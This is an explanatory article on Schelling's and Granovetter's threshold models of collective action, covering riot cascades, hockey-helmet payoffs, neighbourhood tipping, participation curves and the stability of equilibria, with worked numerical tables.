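# Threshold models of collective action: Schelling's participation curve, Granovetter's thresholds and tipping points

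## What is a threshold, and how can one person change what a crowd does?

Threshold models are mathematical models of collective action, such as riots, strikes and protests. They assume that people become more willing to take part as others do, and that people differ in how many others they need to see taking part first. The economist Thomas Schelling and the sociologist Mark Granovetter worked out the basic models between 1969 and 1978. Social scientists have since used them to study revolutions, voting, neighbourhood change and the spread of new technologies. Their best-known result is that two groups with almost the same preferences can behave very differently.

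The standard illustration is a riot. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square. One will riot whatever the others do. Another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on up to the last person, who will join only when all 99 others have. The first person breaks a window. The person who needed to see one rioter then joins, followed by the person who needed to see two, and the riot grows one person at a time until it includes all 100.

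Granovetter then replaced the person who needed to see one rioter before joining with someone who needed to see two. The first rioter still breaks the window, but nobody else is willing to join after seeing only one rioter, so the riot ends with one participant. The other 99 people are unchanged, and the average number of rioters a person needs to see has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

### Thresholds and instigators

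The model covers binary choices whose costs and benefits depend partly on how many other people choose each alternative. Joining a riot is such a choice, because the chance of arrest falls as the number of rioters rises. A person's threshold is the number or share of the group that must have joined before that person joins. At that point, the person begins to see the benefits of joining as greater than the costs. An instigator has a threshold of zero and acts even if nobody else does. Granovetter assigns a threshold of 100% to people who would not join under any circumstances.

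Granovetter chose riots as his example because they are colourful, but the same reasoning applies to more ordinary decisions. Teachers without tenure probably need to see more colleagues strike before they join than teachers with tenure do. Women in a Korean village may wait to adopt birth control until some of their neighbours have. Most people have sat through a boring lecture because too few others had left.

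A threshold describes when someone would act, not why. A committed activist with a job to lose and a bored teenager with no interest in the cause may both have a threshold of 20. A threshold also doesn't imply that other people are the main influence on a decision. Max Weber had given the example of pedestrians who all put up their umbrellas when a shower begins, responding to the rain rather than to each other. Granovetter answers that some of them surely do look at what others are doing. Someone in poor health, wearing a suit that only a dry cleaner can wash, has strong reasons to open an umbrella regardless of what others do, so their threshold is lower. The model is uninteresting only where nearly everyone's threshold is 0% or 100%, because hardly anyone's behaviour then depends on anyone else's.

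### From thresholds to an outcome

To predict what a group will do, one needs to know how many people have each threshold, which is called the threshold distribution. In the original crowd the distribution is flat, with one person at every number from 0 to 99. The cumulative distribution function, F(x), is the share of the group with a threshold of x or lower. Here F(0%) is 1%, because only the instigator has a threshold of zero. F(10%) is 11%, because eleven people have thresholds from 0 to 10, and F(99%) is 100%.

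Now let r(t) be the share of the crowd that is rioting after t rounds, and suppose that 60% are rioting after the second round. Who will be rioting after the third? Everyone with a threshold of 60% or lower, and nobody else. By definition that share is F(60%). The same reasoning works for any round, which gives Granovetter's rule:

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

In words, the share of people rioting in the next round equals the share whose thresholds are at or below the share rioting now. Starting with no one rioting, r(0) = 0, and applying the rule repeatedly produces the two histories below.

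| Round t | Rioters in the original crowd | Rioters in the altered crowd |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 50 | 50 | 1 |
| 99 | 99 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 |

A riot that starts from zero cannot shrink under this rule. F never decreases as x rises, so if the riot did not shrink this round, it will not shrink next round. Each round adds at least one person until a round adds no one, and after that the riot stays the same size. A group of 100 must therefore settle within 100 rounds. It settles at an equilibrium, which is a level of participation r that reproduces itself, so F(r) = r.

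### Why the original crowd is so fragile

The participation curve plots F with the participation that people see on the horizontal axis and the share willing to join on the vertical axis. A 45-degree line, the diagonal, marks the points where the share willing to join equals the share already taking part. Where the curve lies above the diagonal, more people are willing to riot than are rioting, and the riot grows. It stops growing when it reaches a point where the curve meets the diagonal. A cascade is a run of joining in which each act meets the next person's threshold. *Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model* (2026) expresses the same condition for the people a cascade has recruited, as a requirement that the cumulative distribution of their thresholds not fall below a straight line.

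In the original crowd, the curve lies above the diagonal all the way up, but only by one person. When 10 people are rioting, 11 are willing to riot, and when 50 are rioting, 51 are willing.

This makes every member of the crowd indispensable, not just the person with threshold 1. If someone more reluctant replaces the person with threshold 50, the riot stops at 50 people, and the same change at threshold 80 stops it at 80. If someone who needs one companion replaces the instigator, nobody breaks the window. The size of the riot depends on where the lowest gap in thresholds falls, not on how many people are waiting just beyond it. In the altered crowd, two people have threshold 2, but neither joins.

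The altered crowd would also break into a full riot if just one more person threw a stone, whether by mistake or because somebody had paid them to. Its participation curve touches the diagonal at one rioter, where only one person is willing to riot. But once two people are rioting, three are willing, as in the original crowd, and from there upwards the two curves are identical, so the riot would grow to 100.

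Fontanari (2026), in *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population*, works out what happens to an even spread of thresholds as the population becomes very large. In the original crowd, the participation curve is one person away from the diagonal. That margin is 1% of a crowd of 100 but only 0.01% of a crowd of 10,000, and it vanishes in the limit. The curve then lies exactly on the diagonal, and every level of participation is an equilibrium. A disturbance neither grows nor shrinks, so the action stays at whatever size it began.

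An evenly spaced crowd is somewhat contrived, and a different crowd can be very robust. Suppose 20 people are instigators and the other 80 have thresholds of 1 to 80, one person at each. The curve now runs 20 people above the diagonal for most of its length. If any 19 of the 100 became people who never riot, the other 81 would still join. So collective action is precarious when the curve runs close to the diagonal, not whenever people follow the threshold rule. The curve can also run close to the diagonal with less artificial distributions, and Granovetter found a similar jump with bell-shaped (normal) ones.

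A group's average threshold doesn't predict how many people will act. Harris and Topaz (2026), in *Institutional Harm Through Threshold Cascades*, compare two groups of ten with the same average threshold, 4.5. In one group the thresholds run from 0 to 9, and all ten people act. In the other, five people have a threshold of 0 and five have a threshold of 9. The first five act at once, but the rest won't act until nine others have, so turnout is half as large even though this group has five instigators instead of one. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026), a review of research on abrupt change, likewise presents the model's central result as showing that small changes in the distribution of thresholds can produce a jump in the outcome while average preferences stay the same.

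### Why motives cannot be read off outcomes

Granovetter was more interested in how people explain riots than in riots themselves. He imagines newspapers describing the original crowd in the square as "a crowd of radicals engaged in riotous behavior", and the altered crowd as solid citizens who looked on while a "demented troublemaker" broke a window. Both explanations rest on the character of the people present, but the two crowds were almost identical. The outcomes differed because the people's dispositions added up differently. He concludes that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes."

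He aimed this argument at his own discipline, which tended to explain behaviour by norms and values. Early writers on crowds, such as Gustave Le Bon in the 1890s, had treated them as irrational. In 1957 the sociologists Ralph Turner and Lewis Killian offered a more respectful account, emergent norm theory. According to Howard Community College's *Explaining Collective Behavior*, the theory holds that people in an unusual situation are unsure at first how to behave, that norms emerge as they talk and interact, and that those norms then guide what they do. In the early 1960s Neil Smelser listed several conditions for an outbreak of collective behaviour. One, according to OpenStax's *21.1 Collective Behavior*, is the spread of a "generalized belief" that identifies a problem and attributes it to some person or group.

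Granovetter considered such theories an improvement on talk of crowds losing their veneer of civilisation. But he thought they relied on a hidden inference that if most people in a crowd join a riot, most of them must have come to share a norm or belief in favour of rioting, whether or not they held it at the start. The last person to join in the square is a counterexample. That person was willing to riot only when all 99 others were already doing so, and may have disapproved throughout. In an interview with Porter Magee, in *Riots, Reform and the Power of Social Networks*, Granovetter contrasted his idea with the view, popular in the 1960s and 1970s, that people's mentality changes when they are in a crowd. On his account, their mentality stays the same, and they join because the number of others acting has reached the level at which they were always going to act.

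Granovetter cites some real-world evidence for this, from interviews with delinquent boys that the sociologist David Matza published in 1964. Most of the boys did not think it right to commit crimes, or even particularly want to. None of them could admit this without losing status in the group, so their thresholds for something like stealing a car were low, and they joined in. Someone who saw only the thefts would have inferred a norm that most of the boys did not hold. Knowing their thresholds would not have revealed their reluctance either, which came out only in the interviews.

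This example is weaker evidence against the norm theories than it might seem. Granovetter invented both crowds and knew everyone's threshold in advance, so the example shows only that the same turnout is compatible with very different motives. It cannot rule out that new norms emerged in actual riots. Turner and Killian could reply that people get their thresholds by talking and milling about before a riot, and Granovetter accepts that norms help determine thresholds. He claims that a list of norms and preferences is not enough without an account of how they combine, which the norm theories lacked.

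The same problem affects statistical studies that try to explain participation by people's income, education or attitudes. Such a study would predict the same outcome for both crowds in the square, because the crowds are the same by any measure of their members. A group may also do nothing even though most of its members want to act, because there is a gap between its lowest thresholds. An observer would probably mistake this inaction for contentment.

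Game theory, the mathematical study of interdependent decisions, already offered a way to reason about crowds without appealing to norms, but Granovetter objected to how two others had used it. Roger Brown had treated a stampede from a burning theatre as a two-person game, with each individual playing against everyone else taken together, which works only if everyone has the same preferences. Richard Berk had allowed for two types of rioter, militants and moderates, but had them all decide at the same moment, so enough of the crowd had to reach a common assessment before anything could begin. The 100 people in the square all differ, and 99 of them decide in response to what someone else has just done. Replacing each person's full set of payoffs with a single threshold makes this manageable, but thresholds do not show whether anyone is better off at the end.

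### What the simple model assumes

Several things have to be true for the rule r(t + 1) = F(r(t)) to hold exactly.

The model assumes that everyone can see everyone else and gives each person the same weight. This is plausible in a square but much less so across a city. Granovetter gives the example of the 1965 riot in Watts, Los Angeles, which researchers had broken down into more than 1,850 separate incidents over five days. The model also ignores friendship, although people usually care more about what their friends are doing than about what strangers are doing.

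People must also judge the level of participation correctly. Granovetter considers someone with a threshold of 17% who cannot tell 15% from 20%, and suggests treating that person's threshold as 15%. Such imprecision can close gaps in a crowd's thresholds. If the two people with threshold 2 in the altered crowd could not tell one rioter from two, they would join after the first person broke a window, and the riot would go ahead.

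The model requires each person's threshold to stay fixed during the event, though the same person may have a different threshold in another situation. In practice, a threshold can change even during the event. The arrival of a large police contingent makes rioting riskier for most people, and may also make it more appealing to a few with strong political views. Granovetter claims only that thresholds often stay fixed long enough for the group to reach an equilibrium. His dispute with the norm theorists depends heavily on this claim, because a cascade is hard to tell apart from an emerging norm if watching others riot changes people's minds about rioting and not just their estimate of the risk.

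Once the riot has passed a person's threshold, that person also stays in, however large the riot becomes. Without this condition, participation could swing up and down and might never settle.

Finally, the model takes preferences as given. Granovetter calls the question of where they come from "very important" but sets it aside because, he says, most existing literature dealt only with that.

### From neighbourhoods to riots

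The idea of a threshold came from the study of racial segregation in American cities. In *Metropolitan Segregation* (Scientific American, 1957), the political scientist Morton Grodzins described what estate agents already called "tipping". White residents who would accept a few Black neighbours began to move out once the Black share of a building or neighbourhood passed a certain level, the "tip point". This point varied from place to place, but Grodzins believed that the vast majority of white Americans had one. Once a neighbourhood had begun to change, the change rarely stopped or reversed.

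Grodzins wrote mostly as if a neighbourhood had one tip point. Schelling's *Models of Segregation* (1969) broke that point down into the limits of individual residents. In its model, each person stays in an area until the ratio of the other colour to their own exceeds a limit that varies from person to person. The main example has equal numbers of Black and white people. The most tolerant white resident accepts two Black residents for every white one, the median resident accepts one, and the least tolerant accepts none. Black residents have the same range of limits. Up to half of each group could live together contentedly, but the only stable outcomes are an all-white area and an all-Black one.

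The mechanism is the same as in the riot in the square, except that people leave instead of joining. The least tolerant residents go first, which makes the remaining mixture more lopsided and pushes the next residents to their limits. Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, applied this to neighbourhood tipping and noticed that a neighbourhood need not tip at the typical person's limit. If most white Americans can tolerate a Black share of about 20%, neighbourhoods will still tend to tip at percentages quite different from 20%.

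Schelling also concluded before Granovetter did that one can usually not infer individual motives from aggregate patterns, as the abstract of his article states. His model gives the same results for people who want to live apart and for people who prefer a mixed neighbourhood but will not accept being too small a minority in it, so a segregated street is poor evidence that its residents wanted segregation.

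In a footnote to his 1978 paper, Granovetter says that he adapted the idea of behavioural thresholds from Schelling's segregation models. In a 2019 interview with Phenomenal World, *Networks, Weak Ties, and Thresholds*, he traces his interest to a paper by Schelling that he came across in 1971. Hegselmann (2017), in *Thomas C. Schelling and James M. Sakoda*, a history of the segregation models, regards the tipping model as indisputably Schelling's invention but observes that it is now better known as Granovetter's threshold model. Neither man was the first to study choices that depend on other people's choices. Simon Fraser University's *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* lists Herbert Simon's 1954 analysis of voters who prefer to back the winner or the underdog as an early example.

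Granovetter mainly added the sequence in which people join. According to the Simon Fraser University notes, Schelling's general treatment looked for self-sustaining levels of participation and found that there could be several. Granovetter started with nobody taking part and asked where the process would stop, which revealed the effect of a single missing person. Schelling had described the choice itself in more detail. In a 1973 paper on binary choices, he wrote out what each alternative is worth to a person at every level of participation, while Granovetter's model keeps only the point at which joining becomes worthwhile.

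## How did Schelling derive a participation curve from private payoffs?

A hockey stick struck Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins in the head in 1969, when players generally went without helmets. Newsweek reported that individual players didn't adopt helmets because of vanity, fear of ridicule and a belief that helmets would put them at a disadvantage. One player told the magazine that going without a helmet was foolish, that he did it because the others did, and that nobody would mind if the league required helmets.

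Schelling (1973) opened *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* with this story and analysed the wider class of either-or choices in which one person's decision affects what others get, such as whether to get vaccinated, carry a gun or move out of a neighbourhood. One can derive the thresholds in Granovetter's model from the payoffs to the two alternatives.

### Two curves for one choice

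For most of the paper, everyone has the same payoffs, which depend only on how many others join, not on who they are or in what order they decide. Two curves can then describe the whole situation. One shows a person's payoff from joining and the other the payoff from staying out, both plotted against the number of others who join.

To illustrate the helmet case with made-up numbers, suppose a league has 100 players and helmets slow them down a little. A bareheaded player then gains one point for every other player who wears a helmet. A helmeted player gains two points for each, because the ridicule also fades, but loses a fixed 30 points to discomfort and lost speed. If x other players wear helmets, a bareheaded player gets x points and a helmeted player gets 2x − 30.

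| Other players in helmets | Payoff bareheaded | Payoff in a helmet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −30 |
| 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 16 | 16 | 2 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 31 | 31 | 32 |
| 99 | 99 | 168 |

A person's threshold is the level of participation at which the curve for joining rises above the curve for staying out. Here the curves cross at 30, so every player switches to a helmet once more than 30 others wear one. Only two outcomes can last. In one, nobody wears a helmet and everyone gets 0, which could be the situation the player in Newsweek was describing. In the other, everybody wears a helmet and everyone gets 168.

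### The smallest group that gains by joining

A player who puts on a helmet alone gets −30, which is worse than the 0 from doing nothing. If 16 players agree to wear helmets and keep to the agreement, each sees 15 others wearing them and gets 0. In a group of 17, each gets 2. Schelling uses k for the size of the smallest viable coalition, here 17, whose members are better off than if nobody had joined, even if no one else does.

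A group of 17 helmet wearers won't attract anyone else, because an outsider gets 17 points for going without a helmet and would get only 4 by joining. The members are also tempted to leave, since any one of them could go from 2 points to 16 by taking the helmet off. Something has to hold the group together, and Schelling mentions enforceable contracts, coercion and the golden rule.

Once 31 players wear helmets, an outsider gets 32 by joining and 31 by staying out, so the rest join voluntarily. The critical mass is therefore 31, the number at which participation sustains itself and grows. In *Social Reinforcement*, Heal and Kunreuther characterise the smallest group that can tip everyone else from a worse equilibrium to a better one, which in this league is a group of 31. A group of between 17 and 30 can benefit its own members but cannot set off a cascade.

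The effect of population size on k varies from case to case. Shipowners who want a lighthouse need enough contributors to spread the cost thinly, and that number stays the same however many free riders also use the light. Whalers who limit their catch, however many they are, will not gain from their restraint if enough other vessels hunt without limit. Schelling also imagines a harbour that clogs when it holds more than 40 vessels, where owners who join a scheme run their ships only a third of the time. With 100 owners, 90 must join, so that 30 of their ships are running at any moment and the ten outsiders bring the total to 40. With 120 owners, all 120 must join, so adding 20 owners raises k by 30.

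A coalition can also change the payoffs just by existing. A hockey player who chooses to wear a helmet may look timid, but a baseball player whose league requires one at bat does not. Schelling mentions this effect but sets it aside, although it matters a good deal for his opening example. If a rule removes the ridicule, the helmet curve moves up and the players' threshold falls.

### A prisoner's dilemma with more people in it

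In the two-person prisoner's dilemma, each person does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated. Schelling extended the definition to large groups. In his version, each person must always do better by staying out than by joining, everyone must gain when others join, and some group of k people must benefit from joining together. On the graph, both curves rise to the right and never cross.

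If the hockey league shrinks to 25 players and the payoffs stay the same, a player can see at most 24 others in helmets. Even then, going bareheaded gives 24 points and wearing a helmet gives 18. The payoff curves don't cross until 30 others wear helmets, so each player always does better without one. Yet all 25 would rather everyone wore a helmet, for 18 points each, than no one did. This is a many-person prisoner's dilemma. In a league of 12, universal helmets would leave each player with −8 points, so the players would gain nothing from cooperating and there would be no dilemma.

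Schelling therefore describes the many-person prisoner's dilemma as a "truncated dual equilibrium". The 25 players have the same motives and payoff curves as the 100, but there are too few of them to reach the point where joining gives a higher payoff than staying out.

The difference matters most for what a league would have to do. If a helmet rule lapsed after a season, players in the league of 100 would keep their helmets on because each would see 99 others wearing one, but players in the league of 25 would take theirs off. The player's remark that nobody would mind a rule fits both leagues. Some groups need only reach a better outcome, which is then self-enforcing, while others need a contract, central control or some way of making each person's choice conditional on everyone else's. Schelling thought this division more useful than the one between prisoner's dilemmas and everything else.

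Schelling points out that his claim doesn't cover every prisoner's dilemma. It requires payoffs that depend on the number of people who join, not on their share of the group. If players switched when 30% of the league wore helmets, shrinking the league would not remove the crossing. The claim also fails if the two curves run parallel or spread apart, because adding more people will not make them cross.

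### Five people with different payoffs

With identical players, the participation curve is a single step from nobody willing to join below the common threshold to everybody willing above it. The curve is more gradual only if people differ, but the analysis becomes unmanageable if everyone has an arbitrary pair of payoff curves. Schelling therefore lets people differ in one respect at a time. They may vary in how much they like or dislike joining for its own sake, which moves the payoff curve for joining up or down, or in how much they gain from other people's joining, which changes its slope.

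Suppose five friends play hockey on a pond. Going without a helmet is worth 0 to each of them, whatever the others do. Wearing one is worth 4 points more for each other player who wears one, but the friends differ in how much they mind it. Ann rather likes wearing a helmet, and Eve can't stand it. The table gives each friend's payoff from wearing one.

| Friend | 0 others | 1 other | 2 others | 3 others | 4 others | Threshold |
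|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 0 |
| Bob | −5 | −1 | 3 | 7 | 11 | 2 |
| Cal | −7 | −3 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| Dee | −10 | −6 | −2 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Eve | −18 | −14 | −10 | −6 | −2 | Never joins |

Each friend joins once enough others have joined to make the payoff positive. Bob's curve crosses zero at 1.25 others and Cal's at 1.75, but the number of others must be whole, so both have a threshold of 2. The next step is to count how many friends would want to wear a helmet at each number of helmets they might expect to see.

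| Helmets expected | Friends willing to wear one | Number willing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ann | 1 |
| 1 | Ann | 1 |
| 2 | Ann, Bob, Cal | 3 |
| 3 | Ann, Bob, Cal, Dee | 4 |
| 4 | Ann, Bob, Cal, Dee | 4 |
| 5 | Ann, Bob, Cal, Dee | 4 |

Schelling labelled the two choices Left and Right. Plotting the last column against the first gives his "Induced Right Choice" curve, which shows how many people a given number of Right choices would induce to choose Right. This curve is the cumulative distribution of the crossing points, so it is the same as Granovetter's participation curve, F(x).

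Schelling also compares the curve with the 45-degree line, where the number willing equals the number expected. The two are equal at one helmet and at four. If the friends expect only Ann to wear a helmet, only Ann will, and if they expect four helmets, there will be four. If they expect two, three friends will wear helmets, and Dee will join once she sees those three. Both outcomes also hold if people don't count themselves. When four wear helmets, each sees three others, which is enough even for Dee.

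The participation curve rises steadily only if each person's payoff curve for joining crosses their payoff curve for staying out once, from below. Everyone then has a fixed place in the order of joining, and nobody drops out as numbers grow. If some people would leave when the crowd became too large, two points at the same height on the participation curve could represent different sets of people. Granovetter's assumption that nobody leaves a growing riot requires the same condition. He draws the net benefit of rioting for a person with a threshold of 38% as a line that rises and falls, which he allows as long as it crosses zero only once.

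### The seminar

Schelling returned to hockey helmets in the final chapter of *Micromotives and macrobehavior* (1978). According to Simon Fraser University's notes, the book is among the earliest and best-known general accounts of these models. Its examples include attendance at faculty seminars, pick-up volleyball games, jaywalking and applause.

People decide whether to go to a seminar partly by guessing how many others will be there. Kearns (2018), in *Incentives and Collective Behavior*, uses the seminar and volleyball examples to introduce a graph with expected attendance on the horizontal axis and actual attendance on the vertical. To follow attendance over time, one starts at the expected figure, goes up to the curve to find how many will come, across to the diagonal, and then up or down to the curve again.

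On one of Kearns's graphs, the curve lies below the diagonal, so fewer people come than expected and attendance falls to zero. Suppose the share who come is the square of the share expected. If members expect 80% attendance, 64% come. If they expect 64% next time, 41% come, then 17%, then 3%. Attendance falls even though nobody's interest in the subject or willingness to attend a full room has changed.

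In other groups, the outcome depends on how many participants people expect at the start. *Threshold Models* (2009), a textbook chapter, describes a group of ten in which nine people have thresholds between 2 and 8 and the tenth will never take part. The example is about protest rallies, but the numbers work equally well for a seminar. If people expect five participants, seven turn up, then eight, then nine, and participation stays there. If they expect three, two turn up, then one, then nobody. If they expect exactly four, four turn up, but a small change in expectations moves participation towards nine or zero.

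Neither result implies that the members are content. An equilibrium requires only that no one can do better by changing their own choice while everyone else's stays the same. *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* compares it to the body of a hanged man that has stopped swinging, though nobody would insist that the man is all right. *Thomas C. Schelling*, a page of extracts from the book, includes this passage.

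### Shared expectations and Granovetter's sequence

Schelling's method amounts to finding the expectations that would come true if everyone held them. For the five friends, these are one helmet and four helmets. Granovetter's process starts from zero, so Ann puts on a helmet, none of the others is willing to be second, and the process stops at one. His rule gives the first point where the participation curve crosses the diagonal from above, which is the lowest stable equilibrium. The friends can't reach the outcome with four helmets from zero.

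The two methods are closer than they look here. In *Threshold Models*, people expect each period's turnout to equal the previous period's, which gives Granovetter's formula, r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), with expected participation as the starting value. An initial expectation of zero helmets leads to one, while a shared expectation of two leads to four.

The disagreement is over where to start, which depends on the case. A riot starts with nobody rioting, while a weekly seminar starts from last week's attendance, which may be high. Schelling adds that people can observe some choices but not others. Anyone can count the snow tyres around them, but guests often learn how many others are wearing black tie only after they have dressed. When people choose once, without seeing what others choose, there is no sequence to follow. Talking may then be enough to bring about the better outcome, because nobody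 has a reason to choose differently once everyone expects it. If a worse outcome is already established, people may need to organise a switch, as they would to change which side of the road they drive on.

Schelling called his solutions only "potential" equilibria because he had not specified the order and timing of choices or what people knew about each other. Granovetter noted in a footnote that Schelling's 1973 paper did not treat the time sequence and that most of it gave everyone the same payoffs. Bischi and Merlone (2009), in *Global Dynamics in Binary Choice Models with Social Influence*, added an explicit adjustment process to Schelling's model to study which equilibrium a group reaches and when participation swings back and forth. Granovetter's sequence does not account for people who make plans. If the five friends talk in the car on the way to the pond, Bob, Cal and Dee can agree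 to wear helmets before seeing anyone wear one.

*Discrete Choices under Social Influence* (2007) credits Schelling with the first treatment of such choices among people who differ, and with borrowing the idea of critical mass from physics. Schelling was not the first if one counts Herbert Simon's 1954 work on voters. Critical mass explains why the starting point matters so much. Two groups with the same thresholds can end up at very different equilibria if one starts above the critical mass and the other starts below it.

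### What the participation curve leaves out

A threshold shows when a person switches but not how much they gain. If all of Bob's payoffs were multiplied by 100, his threshold would still be 2. Schelling wrote that for each individual the curve gives "an algebraic sign, not a number", and that several different sets of payoff curves could have produced it. Granovetter accepted the same limitation. Unlike the full payoffs used in game theory, a list of thresholds cannot show whether another outcome would make someone better off and nobody worse off.

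The loss matters because the same participation curve can describe a group that benefits as more people join and a group that is harmed. Suppose the five friends are now neighbours deciding whether to carry a visible weapon. In one of Schelling's examples, a person wants a weapon when everyone else carries one and would rather go without when nobody does. Assume that each armed neighbour lowers every other neighbour's payoff by 5 points because of the added danger, whether or not the others are armed, and that the difference between joining and staying out is the same as it was for helmets. Each person's threshold is then unchanged, and so is the participation curve, so again either one person joins or four do.

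| Person | Helmets: one joins | Helmets: four join | Weapons: one joins | Weapons: four join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 14 | 2 | −1 |
| Bob | 0 | 7 | −5 | −8 |
| Cal | 0 | 5 | −5 | −10 |
| Dee | 0 | 2 | −5 | −13 |
| Eve | 0 | 0 | −5 | −20 |

When participation rises from one to four in the helmet case, four of the five people gain and nobody loses, but the same rise in the weapons case leaves all five worse off. Someone who knew only the thresholds could predict both outcomes correctly but couldn't tell which one left people better off.

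Payoff curves can also show gains that voluntary joining would miss. In one of Schelling's graphs, people dislike joining equally but differ in how much they benefit when others join. The participation curve shows participation settling at about 40%. Only the payoff curves show that a coalition of up to 80% would be viable and that, if people's payoffs can be added up, the total is highest when everyone joins. In that case, the 20% who benefit least from others' joining would lose out unless the rest compensated them.

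Ranking two equilibria doesn't always require knowing the full payoffs. Schelling notes that where both payoff curves rise with participation, the equilibrium with more participants is the better one. This also holds when people differ. Those who stay out in both cases gain from the extra joiners, and so do those who join in both. Those who join only at the higher equilibrium would have gained even by staying out, and they joined because that gave them a still higher payoff. If each choice instead becomes more attractive as more people make it, as with two systems of measurement, either equilibrium may be the better one.

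Even this ranking covers only the people whose payoffs are on the graph. Schelling wrote that for people caught in such a dilemma, "organizing a disciplined choice is *their* problem, not necessarily ours." A group that overcomes its dilemma may be racketeers enforcing a code of silence or bigots organising a boycott.

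## Why is the participation curve S-shaped, and what happens where it crosses the diagonal?

The participation curve for the five friends on the pond is a staircase because the number willing to join can only go up by whole people. In a group of thousands, the steps are too small to see, and F(x) becomes a smooth curve. This is the usual description of a very large population, according to *Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model*. Thresholds are then easier to write as shares of the group, such as 0.40.

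Suppose a few people would join very early, a few would wait until nearly everyone else had joined, and most are somewhere in between. If expected participation rises from zero to 10%, it passes only a few people's thresholds, so the share willing to join hardly grows. A rise from 30% to 40% passes many thresholds, so the share grows quickly. When expected participation is already high, few thresholds remain, and the curve flattens again.

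The slope of the curve at participation level x is f(x), the density of thresholds at that level. If participation rises from x by a small amount h, people with thresholds between x and x + h become willing to participate, and they make up about f(x) × h of the group. A slope of 2 means that one more percentage point of participation makes another 2% of the group willing. When the density has a single peak, the curve is steepest at the peak and flatter on either side.

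*Threshold Models* works through a group whose thresholds follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.20. The standard deviation measures spread, and here about two-thirds of the group have thresholds between 0.20 and 0.60. The participation curve is

F(x) = Φ((x − 0.40) / 0.20)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

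| Participation expected | Share willing to join | Slope of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.3% | 0.27 |
| 10% | 6.7% | 0.65 |
| 20% | 15.9% | 1.21 |
| 30% | 30.9% | 1.76 |
| 40% | 50.0% | 1.99 |
| 50% | 69.1% | 1.76 |
| 60% | 84.1% | 1.21 |
| 80% | 97.7% | 0.27 |
| 100% | 99.9% | 0.02 |

A normal distribution extends indefinitely in both directions, so a few people in this group have thresholds below 0 or above 1. The 2.3% below 0 are instigators, and the 0.13% above 1 never join. Granovetter suggested reading negative thresholds as degrees of radicalism that may matter ideologically but lead to the same action.

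A normal distribution of thresholds produces an S-shaped curve, but other distributions can too. In *Threshold Models of Interpersonal Effects in Consumer Demand*, Granovetter and Soong (1986) used distributions shaped like an upside-down parabola, with most thresholds moderate and fewer towards either end. The simplest has density f(x) = 6x(1 − x), which gives the S-shaped curve F(x) = 3x² − 2x³. This curve meets the diagonal at 0, 0.5 and 1.

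### Three crossings

In the table above, the curve starts at 2.3%, above the diagonal. It is below the diagonal at 10% and 20%, just above it at 30%, and just below it at 100%. It therefore crosses the diagonal three times, and solving F(x) = x numerically gives crossings at 3.3%, 28.8% and 99.9%.

All three crossings are equilibria, but they behave differently when participation is slightly above or below them. The next table applies Granovetter's rule, r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), from three starting points.

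| Round | Starting from 0% | Starting from 28% | Starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 28.0% | 30.0% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| 2 | 3.0% | 26.5% | 32.4% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 24.9% | 35.1% |
| 4 | 3.3% | 22.6% | 40.4% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 19.2% | 50.8% |
| 6 | 3.3% | 14.9% | 70.6% |
| 7 | 3.3% | 10.5% | 93.7% |
| 8 | 3.3% | 7.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 4.0% | 99.9% |

The equilibrium at 28.8% is the tipping point. A group that starts at 28% drifts down towards 3.3%, while one that starts at 30% ends up with nearly everyone taking part. *Threshold Models of Social Influence* (Watts and Dodds, 2009) compares such an equilibrium to a switch, because small differences near it lead to opposite outcomes, while even large differences elsewhere may lead to the same one.

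The slope explains why. Call an equilibrium x* and suppose that participation is a small distance d away from it. Because the curve is nearly straight over a short distance, the next round's participation is approximately

F(x* + d) ≈ x* + f(x*) × d

Near an equilibrium, each round multiplies the distance from it by the slope of the curve. At the low equilibrium the slope is 0.37, so a disturbance of one percentage point shrinks to 0.37 points after one round and 0.14 after two. At the tipping point the slope is 1.71, and the same disturbance grows to 1.71 points and then 2.9. At the high equilibrium the slope is 0.02, and a disturbance nearly disappears in one round. An equilibrium is stable if the slope there is below 1 and unstable if it is above 1, which is also the condition Granovetter and Soong give. The curve crosses the diagonal from above at a stable equilibrium and from below at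 a tipping point.

As Schelling noticed with neighbourhoods, a group need not tip at the typical person's threshold. Here the average threshold is 40%, but the tipping point is 28.8%. When 40% are taking part, half the group is willing to, so participation is already growing fast. If thresholds are normally distributed with a mean below 50%, the curve is above the diagonal at the mean, and any tipping point lies below the mean. If the mean were 60% with the same spread, the tipping point would be 71.2%. The tipping point equals the mean only when the mean is exactly 50%.

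### Lowering everyone's threshold

Suppose a workforce is deciding whether to strike, and a union hardship fund makes striking less costly. If the fund lowers everyone's threshold by the same amount, the mean falls, the spread stays the same and the curve shifts to the left. The table lists the equilibria for several means, with the standard deviation fixed at 0.20.

| Mean threshold | Low equilibrium | Tipping point | High equilibrium |
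|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.1% | None | None |
| 0.64 | 0.1% | 83.4% | 91.7% |
| 0.60 | 0.1% | 71.2% | 96.7% |
| 0.50 | 0.7% | 50.0% | 99.3% |
| 0.40 | 3.3% | 28.8% | 99.9% |
| 0.36 | 8.3% | 16.6% | 99.9% |
| 0.35 | None | None | 99.9% |

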